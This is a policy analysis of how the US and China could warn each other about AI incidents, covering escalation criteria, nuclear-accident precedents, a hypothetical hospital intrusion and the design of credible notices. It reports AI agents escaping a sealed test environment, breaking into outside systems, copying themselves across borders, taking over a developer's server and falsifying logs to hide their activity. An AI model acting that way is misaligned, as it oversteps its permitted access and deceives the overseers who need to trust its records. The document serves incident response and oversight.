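The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its scheme with antitrust compliance in mind. Such schemes usually comply by limiting what members share and how they use it, which keeps commercial plans out of the exchange. Antitrust law is a much weaker reason for not telling a victim. OpenAI did not need antitrust advice to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, and a company that cites antitrust law in such a case is probably worried about liability.

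### What to tell the public

The strongest reason to withhold details of an attack is that other people could use them to repeat it before every affected company has repaired its systems. Confidentiality also encourages people to report near misses, which would otherwise stay unknown because they cause no visible damage. Early accounts are also often wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face could say only that an autonomous agent of unknown origin had attacked it, and some readers probably suspected a foreign government.

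But outsiders find things that companies miss or don't mention. The Next Web reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with asking many of the best questions about the July breach, including how hard the sealed test environment had been to escape. Publication can also prompt other developers to check their own records for similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches, which went back to April, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, though it may have been about to do so anyway.

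These considerations conflict less than they seem to, because the dangerous details are mostly not the ones other possible victims need. They need to know quickly that an incident has happened, what kind of system caused it and whether it has stopped, but rarely how it was done. OpenAI announced the July breach within a day of understanding it and published its technical report five weeks later, after working with Hugging Face and JFrog on repairs. The executives who wanted answers on 24 July had to wait, but the delay was defensible. A similar delay is much harder to defend in the Medicare case, because the victim did not know either.

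## Which AI incidents should trigger a warning, and who should send it?

OpenAI's agents got into an Australian health portal in June 2026 and exploited a flaw in JFrog's software eight days later. If OpenAI had reported both incidents to the US government the next morning, an official would have had to decide whether to tell Australia about the portal at once, and whether to tell China about either incident. A government has to warn its rival before it is certain, or the warning will come too late, but if it passes on every report, the rival will stop reading them.

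Four proposals offer a starting point. Ruhl suggested in 2024 that the United States and China write an AI version of the 1971 accidents agreement. Karson and Koh want a narrow channel for notices between civilian agencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that would write the rules for notices and review incidents afterwards. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, try to work out which incidents deserve an international response, but don't propose a channel. The channel and forum proposals both come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so any points they agree on count as one institute's opinion.

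| | Hotline | Notification channel | Standing forum | Escalation criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Civilian and military AI; US and China | Shared technical risks; US and China; no hostile acts traced to a state | Civilian and military AI; US and China | Any country and, on paper, any field |
| **Triggers** | Examples, no list | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | For the forum to define | Eight criteria |
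| **Endpoints** | Not named | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | Appointed representatives, with groups of technical, industry and cybersecurity staff | Not named |
| **Procedure** | A new line, or an agreement to use old ones | Voluntary notices in three tiers, with routine contact in between | Notification rules, introduced in phases | Escalate, alert or drop |
| **Review afterwards** | None | Periodic renewal of the channel | Joint consultation and review | Assessors revise their first estimate |

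Ruhl's stray drone in the South China Sea is the kind of event most likely to start a shooting war, which is a good reason to cover military systems. But a message about the drone should come from people who can order other drones to stay away. Godek and Elmgren would therefore adapt existing defence channels for military AI that acts in the physical world. Their model is the 1998 agreement on maritime safety talks, and they argue that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. China suspended those talks for twenty months from August 2022, so the precedent suggests that a forum can recover from a rupture, but one that stayed available during the rupture would be more useful.

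Besides accidents, Ruhl suggests giving notice of major AI training runs and new military AI systems, like the notice of missile launches in the 1971 agreement. In 2024 he could cite an American executive order that required companies to tell their own government about such runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The comparison with missiles is also weak, because announcing a launch reveals little that the other side's radar wouldn't detect anyway, while a rival would learn from notice of a training run when to expect the next model.

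In one of Ruhl's stronger examples, China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has built a system that is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, so China calls Washington. As Bessent describes the channel, each side warns about its own models. Neither government owns this system, so neither would have to warn the other about it.

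The most important disagreement is over whether a warning should depend on intent. Karson and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state. Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours. They also note that the international health rules require governments to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Washington and Beijing tried a rule that depended on intent in 2015, when they agreed not to steal trade secrets online to help their own companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and notes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

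It seems better to leave intent out of the trigger. In the invented hospital case, State A should report that a company's agent has entered a foreign network, regardless of who sent it, and the two governments can argue about motives later. A government that ordered the attack won't report it whether or not the trigger includes intent.

### How the escalation criteria work

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria and kept those that were relevant, had a precedent in another field and were practical to apply with limited information. An assessor works through the result in order:

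1. Did an AI system help cause the event? Doubtful cases stay in while someone looks for evidence.
2. Do the rules exclude the field, such as defence? The framework excludes none.
3. Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? An AI system may have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone may have stolen the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) without confirmed containment. Or the developer may be unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of these means immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
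4. Is the event part of a pattern? The assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. Related incidents count together.
5. How bad is the harm? Assessors rate it on a five-level scale in each of ten categories, and level 4 or 5 in any one means escalation.
6. Does stopping the incident need help from abroad? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or someone in another country has to act to contain it.
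7. Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others, even though the incident is over? If so, the assessor escalates it.
8. Was it a near miss that could happen to other developers or in other countries? If it could have caused severe harm, the assessor sends an alert, which offers information or support without mobilising an international response.

The assessor drops everything else.

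Permanence is the hardest of these to judge, so Gomez and colleagues break it into four stages: whether anyone can halt the process that is causing harm, whether its operator can regain control, whether engineers can restore the data and software, and whether society can recover what it lost, such as trust in an institution. At each stage the assessor estimates *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. Nobody knows *D* a few hours into an incident, so the assessor starts with the highest value that fits the first reports and revises it later. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when a loss may be permanent and better information is on its way, it is worth giving something up to keep your options open.

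In the hospital case, *D* at the first stage would be close to 0 once the engineer had stopped the agent, if hers were the only copy. At 08:00 she has not checked for other copies, so under the rule she would have to assume that they exist, and there is in fact one in State C.

### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed. Five incidents met the criteria for escalation, two met those for an alert, and three met neither. The incidents to escalate included a spying campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. One of the two alert cases involved Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database within three minutes and found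 about 1.5 million access tokens.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a traceable cause, which are the events a crisis channel exists for. They worked badly for harm that accumulates. At its peak, the Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of real people an hour, including some of children. Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of why this incident escalated. In one, they attribute it to the severity rating for all the images together. In the other, they attribute it to the spread across borders and call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. A regulator would need to know which account is right, but the answer matters less for a crisis line, because Karson and Koh reasonably leave slow problems out.

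A more important inconsistency is that the team dropped the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets because it was military, although the criteria exclude no field. They estimated that it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten incidents. They raise the possibility of referring such cases elsewhere, which would be essential for a hotline between two armed rivals.

The test also showed that the necessary information is scattered. Developers hold the logs and internal safety assessments, and are unlikely to share them with a registry unless the law requires it. Nobody can spot a pattern that spans several developers until those developers share data in compatible forms. Shared data still would not have exposed a Russian campaign that flooded the internet with propaganda, because the campaign left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists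 and media auditors found it. The company running Moltbook held the data on that case, so a rule that applies only to model developers might have missed it.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend working out who can observe what at each stage of an incident and setting escalation points accordingly. This helps in choosing between two triggers in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo suggested a warning whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. At 08:00 the company in State A can see that its agent has entered a network without permission, but it can't see the ambulances. Triolo's trigger would therefore produce a warning that morning, while Chan's would have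 to wait until somebody told the company whose network it was.

Triolo's trigger would catch many trivial events, since an agent that opens a single page without permission has also gained unauthorised access. The ten test cases can't show how often this would happen. Gomez and colleagues picked them to cover different kinds of risk and graded the results themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how the criteria would work on a year of ordinary reports.

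### A model from nuclear accidents

Reactor number four at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not publicly announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in Vienna. It took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

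The duty to notify applies to accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste facilities, and in other listed activities such as transporting radioactive material. It arises when an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The government must then immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and must also notify the agency itself. This duty falls on the government even if a private company runs the plant.

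The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. According to the IAEA, governments must also report other data essential for assessing the situation. The convention's fifth article lists these:

- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
- the general characteristics of the release, including its quantity and composition
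- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release is likely to behave over time

A government sends the information it has and updates it at intervals. It may report an assumed cause, so it doesn't have to wait for an investigation.

An AI agreement could copy much of this. The words "likely" and "may" let a government act before harm occurs, whereas California's AI law mostly requires harm first. The rule on private operators would prevent a government from keeping quiet on the grounds that the agent belonged to a company. Governments that do not talk to each other can send a nuclear notice through the agency in Vienna, but AI has no equivalent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes might have become one, but it left China out when it started in 2024. MacCarthy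 and Schonander (2026) regret that omission in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

The convention's main weakness is that the country where an accident happens decides whether the accident could matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no government has admitted to an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify. Its neighbours could at least detect the radiation themselves. State B has network traffic that points to a country but doesn't show whether anyone gave an order.

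### Four hundred reports, four warnings

In this example with invented numbers, American developers send their government 400 incident reports in a year, and four of them call for a warning to China. Officials use a filter that catches 90 per cent of the reports that need a warning and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest.

On average, the screening catches 3.6 of the four reports that matter, but it also passes 5 per cent of the other 396, which is 19.8. China therefore receives about 23 warnings, of which about 15 per cent are needed. Reports that don't matter outnumber those that do by 99 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces most of the warnings.

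| | Needed warnings sent | Needless warnings sent | Share that are needed | Needed warnings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original filter** | 3.6 | 19.8 | 15% | 0.4 |
| **Stricter filter: catches 50%, wrongly passes 0.5%** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| **Original filter, but 4,000 reports and still four that matter** | 3.6 | 199.8 | 2% | 0.4 |

The stricter filter makes each warning more believable, but it misses half of the incidents that matter. The last row shows what could happen if a new law made companies report many more minor events. The extra reports would help domestic regulators learn, but they would overload the foreign channel unless officials also improved the filter.

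Twenty-three warnings a year would be manageable for a duty officer but too many for a president. They would arrive about once every sixteen days, and a president would soon stop taking urgent calls that came that often and were usually false alarms.

The filter should also depend on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If missing a needed warning does a hundred times as much damage as sending a needless one, officials should loosen the filter and report anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being serious. But a needless warning wastes the recipient's time and also reveals a weakness in the sender's AI industry to a rival. Twenty unnecessary disclosures a year would be hard to defend in Congress. They might also make needed warnings less effective, if Chinese officials came to assume that the next one was needless too.

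The two governments would struggle to learn how well their filter worked. With four serious incidents a year, a filter that catches 90 per cent of them has a 66 per cent chance of catching all four, and one that catches 70 per cent has a 24 per cent chance. A first year without a miss would therefore be weak evidence that the filter worked well. The joint reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would help, especially if they covered near misses and needless warnings, which would give the reviewers more than four cases to learn from.

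### Sending doubtful cases at a lower level

A channel with more than one tier gives officials options between an urgent warning and silence. Karson and Koh propose three tiers, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's (2026) distinction between continuous information sharing, reports of particular events and incident response. Gomez and colleagues' alerts serve a similar purpose for near misses.

In the example, all 23 warnings could go to the Chinese duty office as routine notices, and specialists on both sides would then review each one. If they passed on 90 per cent of the needed warnings and 10 per cent of the others, senior officials would receive about five urgent warnings a year, of which 62 per cent would be needed. The specialists would fail to pass on about one needed warning every three years, but the Chinese duty office would already have the notice and could reopen the case. Under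 the stricter filter, China would receive no notice at all of two serious incidents a year.

These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the specialists' mistakes are independent of the filter's. If both rely on the same company's account of what its agent did, they may make the same mistake.

Tiers also let an embarrassed government play down an incident by reporting it in too low a tier. India, for example, could have filed a routine notice about a maintenance problem when its missile went astray in 2022. To discourage this, the receiving side should be able to raise a notice to a higher tier, and certain events should always go in the top tier. The World Health Organization has a similar list of diseases, including smallpox and SARS, for which governments must report any case, however mild the outbreak looks.

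Gomez and colleagues' three triggers for immediate escalation could serve as the AI list, but one of them, the theft of model weights, is difficult to include. Karson and Koh count theft by a third party among the shared risks, and both governments have reason to fear criminals obtaining a dangerous model. But a warning would also tell the other government that a stolen copy existed, and its intelligence services might try to find it. Washington would have to rule out China as the thief before it called. Loss of control is a better candidate, because neither government could expect to gain from a system that its developer cannot stop.

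### Who should be at each end?

Ruhl would allow governments to use the existing lines, which would avoid negotiating new ones. Washington and Moscow set a precedent for this in 2013 with the link between their nuclear centres. Karson and Koh object that the American-Chinese lines are slow, lack people who understand AI, have no agreed procedures for it and tend to fail when relations are bad. They note that China did not answer the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

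New staff and standard forms would fix the first three problems, whatever the equipment. The last is political, and ChinaTalk warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. Karson and Koh hope that civilian agencies would be less exposed to political shocks than military ones. This is plausible, but the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 was not a military line. Their suggestion of regular non-emergency exchanges seems more promising. Officials who have exchanged routine notices for a year will find it easier to send an awkward one, and they will notice before a crisis if the other side stops answering.

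The harder choice is between people who understand the incident and people with the authority to make decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the staff who know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the capacity to evaluate the models. It names about nine American bodies with some role, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and none is clearly in charge.

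Karson and Koh propose that each country pair two agencies. On the American side, the State Department would lead with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. State already runs the American end of the nuclear centres' link, with a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh imagine an AI centre with a diplomat in charge and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models and has good access to the leadership. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, which would be a larger role than it had in the 2024 talks, where it was only a supporting agency, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

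MacCarthy and Schonander also want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation. But in July 2026 they thought the next phase of talks could not deliver a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. They preferred that the governments regularly exchange testing methods, and perhaps promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. Two months later the governments agreed to set up a channel but announced no red lines, so their prediction was about half right. The exchange they proposed would still be worthwhile, because the experts would meet before they had to discuss an accident.

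Leaders should receive only the top tier of notices. A technical duty office can handle 23 notices a year, most of them needless, and can ask the follow-up questions that a president can't. It will sometimes be slow to recognise a political crisis, so it should have instructions to copy the leaders' offices whenever an incident involves nuclear command, kills people or could lead to retaliation. The leaders can then decide whether to call each other while the specialists keep exchanging facts.

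### The hospital case, one handover at a time

Suppose States A and B have set up such duty offices. The engineer stops the agent at 08:00, six hours after it entered the hospital's network. Each handover after that takes 45 minutes, including the time to find and persuade the right person.

| Starts | Handover | Who may stay silent | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **08:00** | Engineer to the company's incident team | The engineer or her manager | The agent has stopped, so the problem looks solved |
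| **08:45** | Incident team to State A's duty office | The company's lawyers or executives | They want to know whose network it was before they admit anything |
| **09:30** | State A's duty office to its foreign ministry | The duty officer | The report mentions no harm, so it seems to fall below the threshold |
| **10:15** | State A's foreign ministry to State B's duty office | A minister in State A | Relations are bad, and State B might publish the admission |
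| **11:00** | State B's duty office to its ministers | The duty officer's superiors | They suspect a trick |
| **11:45** | State B's ministers to the hospital | The ministers or their intelligence service | They want to check the story first |

The hospital gets the message at 12:30, four and a half hours after the engineer understood that something was wrong. That might be soon enough to prevent retaliation. But if each handover has a 90 per cent chance of happening, the message gets all the way through only 53 per cent of the time. It can fail without malice, because everyone in the table has a reason to hold it back that would sound sensible to colleagues.

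The engineer's silence is the hardest to prevent, because at 08:00 she may not think of the event as an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. A trigger she can check without knowing about the hospital would help, such as an agent entering a network that the agent's operator had no permission to test.

The company's lawyers have a legitimate role, since the Frontier Model Forum says that a developer's technical, legal and security teams jointly lead its response to an incident. But the lawyers could advise on the wording of the first notice without having the power to delay it. A legal duty to report within hours would remove that power, provided that the time limit ran from the agent's entry into the network and the duty did not depend on proof of harm.

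The minister's discretion is harder to remove. Few ministers will want the duty office to send the first notice on its own authority, because a junior official could then admit something to a rival during a diplomatic quarrel. As a compromise, the office could send the notice after thirty minutes unless the minister objects in writing. The minister would keep a veto but would have to use it deliberately, and an investigator could later ask why. If rules removed both the company's discretion and the minister's, four uncertain handovers would remain and the chance of success would rise to 66 per cent.

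The table leaves out State C, even though a copy of the agent is still running in its data centre. Karson and Koh prefer a channel between two countries because having fewer parties means lower costs and fewer competing agendas. That makes sense for rivals who need to avoid a war, but State C needs to know which machine to switch off. A rule like the nuclear convention's would require State A to notify every country at risk, and State A's duty office could send State C the same form.

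State B doesn't have to wait for any of this. By 08:00 it knows that the traffic comes from State A, and its duty office could ask State A's whether the agent belongs to a company there. State A's duty officer probably wouldn't know, but could ask every developer in the country within minutes. An engineer who had just stopped an agent in somebody else's network would then have a new reason to speak up.

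## What can a warning say, and why should it be believed?

At 10:15, State A's foreign ministry is ready to write to State B, but it has only the information the engineer could give her company. She knows that the agent got into another network and that she stopped it, but not that the network belongs to a hospital. Nobody has found the copy in State C. The ministry could wait for a fuller account, but State B's ministers are already discussing whether somebody has attacked them.

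### A first message

State A could send something like this, with all times in State B's time zone:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| **Reference** | A-17, first notice. Real event, not an exercise. |
| **What happened** | At about 02:00 today an AI agent entered a network in State B without permission, using a supplier's password. A private company in State A operates the agent. We attach the network addresses and the name of the account. |
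| **What we know** | The company reports that it stopped the agent at 08:00. We have not checked this. The agent may have changed access settings. |
| **What we do not know** | Whose network it is, what harm the agent has done, whether other copies are running, and why it left its assigned network. We have found no sign that anyone ordered this, but we are still investigating. |
| **What we are doing** | The company is looking for other copies and preserving its records. |
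| **What we ask** | Cancel the supplier's password. Preserve the records of the affected machines. Tell us whether the traffic has stopped and whether anyone is in danger. |
| **Next message** | By 12:15, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline that a government could use to explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At 10:15 State A can honestly say only that it is still investigating, so it doesn't call the event an accident in its message. If it did, and the records later showed that someone had ordered the operation, State B would have good reason to ignore State A's next message, even if that message were true.

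State A also separates what it has checked from what the company told it. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that governments use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to report their own actions, so the sender understands what it is reporting. State A, however, is passing on a company's account of a system that no official has seen.

The promise to write again is easy to make. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), a report on hotlines for nuclear crises, warns that a long wait for a reply can cause distress and confusion that make escalation more likely. If the warning gives a fixed time for the next message, State B knows how long a silence to expect.

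### What to leave out

Karson and Koh would limit their proposed channel to factual, technical information about the incident and rule out using it to settle who was to blame or to exchange intelligence. State A would still have to decide which technical facts to send.

| Detail | How it helps State B | What it gives away | When to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addresses, times and the stolen password's owner** | Finds the affected machines and locks the agent out | Very little, since State B's own records contain most of it | At once |
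| **Settings the agent changed** | Helps the hospital restore its systems | A little about how the agent works | As soon as the company has a list |
| **How to recognise other copies** | Helps States B and C search for them | How the developer tracks its agents | Early, to specialists only |
| **An unrepaired flaw in common software** | Lets other organisations protect themselves | A means of attacking everyone who uses it | A temporary safeguard first, the flaw itself later |
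| **The agent's full record** | Helps explain the cause | The model's abilities, its instructions and the client's weak points | Later, through a third party |
| **How State A's government found out** | Hardly at all | Possibly an intelligence source | Never |

The details most useful for containment are mostly the least secret. For example, State B can cancel a password without knowing how the model works.

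Warnings that draw on intelligence sources need more care. Suppose State A's spies know that the network belongs to a hospital because they have been reading State B's e-mail. Naming the hospital would reveal the spying, and asking whose network it is would be a small lie. State A could mark the notice as urgent and leave the name out, because the network addresses are enough for State B to find the hospital.

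Companies have a different worry, that a flaw they volunteer through a government channel could become the reason for a ban on their model. According to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The governments could promise to use notices only for containment, much as the Frontier Model Forum restricts how its members use shared information. But such a promise between rivals would be hard to enforce, and it is safer not to disclose the flaw until containment requires it.

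### How far should State B believe it?

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche supports an AI hotline. But he finds it unclear how, after an incident like OpenAI's, Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Just claiming it was an accident would do little to reassure the other side.

Suppose State B thinks an incident is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that a government responsible for an accident would say so 95 per cent of the time, and that an attacker would falsely claim an accident 60 per cent of the time to avoid retaliation. Over 100 accidents and 100 attacks, State B would receive 155 claims of an accident, of which 95 would be true. A claim would therefore raise its belief in an accident from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent.

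Suppose that State A can offer evidence that would be available in 90 per cent of accidents and that an attacker could produce in 10 per cent of attacks. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, State B would see this evidence in 90 of the accidents and 10 of the attacks. On its own, the evidence raises State B's confidence that the incident was an accident to 90 per cent.

Once the evidence has arrived, the claim of an accident adds almost nothing, because a government that fakes evidence will certainly also claim an accident. All ten attacks with fake evidence would then come with a claim, so the combined figure stays at about 90 per cent. It would be 93 per cent only if the claim and the evidence were independent.

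State B's starting belief matters a great deal, and so does silence from State A. If State A sends no claim, the incident is one of only five accidents or one of 40 attacks.

| Belief in an accident beforehand | After a claim | After evidence | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| **50%** | 61% | 90% | 11% |
| **80%** | 86% | 97% | 33% |

The figures for silence apply only if State A knows about the incident and has had time to write. At 03:00 nobody in State A knew about it, so its silence then was not evidence of guilt.

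These percentages could also change with experience. If attackers notice that claiming an accident gains them time, more of them will do it, and once they do so as often as governments reporting real accidents, State B will learn nothing from the claim. Evidence stays informative longer because an attacker has to give something up to produce it. During the Berlin crisis, the White House similarly took Soviet actions more seriously than Soviet words.

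### What would count as evidence

The September 2026 agreement does not provide for this kind of evidence. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and channel have no verification or enforcement mechanisms. States A and B would have to arrange their own.

| Evidence | What State B can check | How an attacker could fake it |
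|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed shutdown** | The traffic stopped when State A says it did | Easily, by stopping once it has what it wanted or leaving a hidden way back in |
| **A list of every change** | The hospital reverses the changes and its systems work | By leaving one change out, though an honest-looking list gives up most of the access it gained |
| **Logs that a third party has checked** | The logs match copies or codes stored before the dispute | By staging a plausible task in advance |
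| **The client's confirmation** | The client ordered a security test that night | By using a front company |
| **The copy in State C** | State C's own investigators examine the machine | By planting an innocent-looking copy there beforehand |

Shutting down the agent is the quickest evidence to provide, but also the weakest. It shows that someone in State A controls the agent, which would be true whether the incident was a deliberate attack or a company's accident.

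Logs can be much stronger evidence if the company prepares them before anything goes wrong. Every few minutes, its computers could calculate a short code from the latest log and send it to an outside body. Changing even one line would change the code, so the auditor could tell if anybody had edited the log later. The code doesn't show that the log was true when it was recorded. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company could hand over false records in good faith, so the recording system has to be out of the agent's reach.

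The copy in State C would be the best evidence in this case, because State A cannot alter the machine once State C's police have it. If investigators find the same routine test for the same paying client on it, an elaborate plot against one hospital becomes much less likely. But they might need days, and State C's government might be an ally of one side. State B has only hours to decide how to respond, and most of the evidence in the table would arrive after that. Only the shutdown, the client's word and perhaps the logs could be available that morning, and the logs would be useful in time only if the two governments had already agreed on who would check them.

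### Four ways to misuse the line

A false reassurance can give an attacker time. Georgi Bolshakov carried one to Robert Kennedy in 1962 without knowing it was false. State B can protect itself by acting only on requests that would be sensible even if State A were lying. Cancelling a stolen password, for example, is sensible whether the incident is an accident or an attack. Installing a repair program from State A, or switching off a monitoring tool so that State A's engineers can connect, would be very dangerous in an attack, so an agreement should prohibit such requests.

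States could also use the channel to extract information from each other. State B could invent an intrusion and ask State A whether one of its agents was responsible, hoping to learn how closely State A monitors its developers. State A could ask what had failed at the hospital and learn which systems were weak. A rule could require anyone who asks a question to supply addresses and times that the other side can compare with its own records, and limit the first answer to yes, no or "we are looking". A yes would still show that State A can trace its agents, but the answer would reveal little else.

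Flooding a channel is easier now because an AI system can write thousands of plausible notices. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Suppose State B has two duty officers who each need 20 minutes to check a notice. They can handle six an hour, so 60 false notices would occupy them for ten hours, and a real one among them would wait about five hours on average. A cap on urgent notices would help, provided a government could exceed it by having a senior official telephone the other side.

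Officials can be impersonated without AI. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. American officials then reached the real minister, who had made no such call. In June 2025, somebody used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers. The attempt was not very convincing, but the tools have improved since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists AI-generated audio and video among the developments that could disrupt crisis communication.

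Two offices can authenticate messages with a shared secret key instead of relying on a familiar voice or style. The sender's device uses the key to calculate a short tag from each message, and the receiver's device repeats the calculation. The tags won't match if somebody changed the message or sent it without the key. A serial number in the message stops anyone from recording a genuine notice and sending it again later. None of this helps if an official with the right key is lying or being coerced. The Nautilus Institute's report therefore suggests "distress codes", which an operator can slip into a message to show that the system is no longer safe.

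### CATALINK

That report introduced CATALINK, a proposed hotline for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The idea came out of workshops at Stanford in 2019, where Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested building a hotline from parts simple enough for every user to inspect. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines and connect more than two countries.

Each leader would have a Puck, a small computer that encrypts and sends short texts and perhaps images. Its design would be public, down to the processor, and each country would build its own from components it trusts, so nobody would have to accept a rival's device. A component called the Broker would choose a route for each message, and a network called ROCCS would carry it over whatever links still worked, such as the internet, satellites, cables or radio relays on ships. The network would send encrypted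 traffic constantly so an eavesdropper could not tell when a real message went out. Two leaders could write to each other only after exchanging encryption keys in person.

It would take at least about ten minutes to switch on a Puck and then write, send, decrypt and translate a message. The Nautilus Institute thinks that agreeing on and translating messages in advance could make this much faster. It roughly estimated that a prototype Puck would cost $10–12 million and the network $18–22 million over two years, which is cheap by the standards of nuclear equipment.

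Six years after the original report, no nuclear-armed state appears to have adopted CATALINK. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that runs the project, has Swiss and German support through 2027. *The CATALINK Brief*, which the institute published in May 2026, says the system needs the support of most of the nine nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them.

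CATALINK, a network that can survive a nuclear war, would do little to speed up the warning in the hospital case. Ordinary networks are working that morning. As on 6 June 1967, the delay comes from people finding one another and agreeing on what to write, which here includes a meeting with lawyers. CATALINK's procedures would be more useful than its radios, because two AI duty offices could exchange keys in person and store translated messages without building new equipment.

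The equipment might suit AI companies better. The 2020 report mentions that a similar system could serve a company's incident team when the company's network and passwords were no longer safe. OpenAI's agents took over one of its servers in 2026, and a developer in that position should assume that its agents may be able to read its e-mail. A separate, very simple device for calling other developers and the government would be worth having.

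### Forms, words and rehearsals

A standard form lets the two sides settle most of the wording before a crisis. The nuclear centres use short, formatted messages, and Al-Sayed suggests that drawing up similar forms for AI could also make governments think through technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. To design a box for "other copies", for example, State A would have to ask who in the country would know whether there are any. Karson and Koh suggest starting from existing reporting frameworks, such as the OECD's.

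A form works only if both sides understand its terms the same way. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American translator reading that a company had an *anquan* incident could write "safety incident", which sounds like an accident, or "security incident", which sounds like a break-in. Jiang has a similar concern about "meaningful human control", since two governments could use the phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy.

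American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a participant from Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it was meant partly to help them understand why the two sides define terms differently. Duty officers need a narrower glossary, perhaps thirty terms with fixed translations and an example of each. Each side could write the rest of a message in its own language, as on the 1963 hotline. The receiver could then send back a one-line summary of what it thinks the sender has asked for, which would catch many mistakes within minutes.

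People should also check anything that software drafts or translates. According to War on the Rocks, a false AI-generated intelligence report almost led to war between Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. The article gives few details, so it is hard to tell how close the two countries came. A false statement would be even more dangerous in an official notice, because the receiver would have no reason to suspect a machine error.

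Regular test messages show that the line works and is staffed, and they establish a pattern. War on the Rocks argues that a rival's departure from habits formed through confidence-building measures can serve as an early warning. If State A's duty office has answered a daily test for a year and then misses two in a row, State B has a reason to ask why before any incident occurs.

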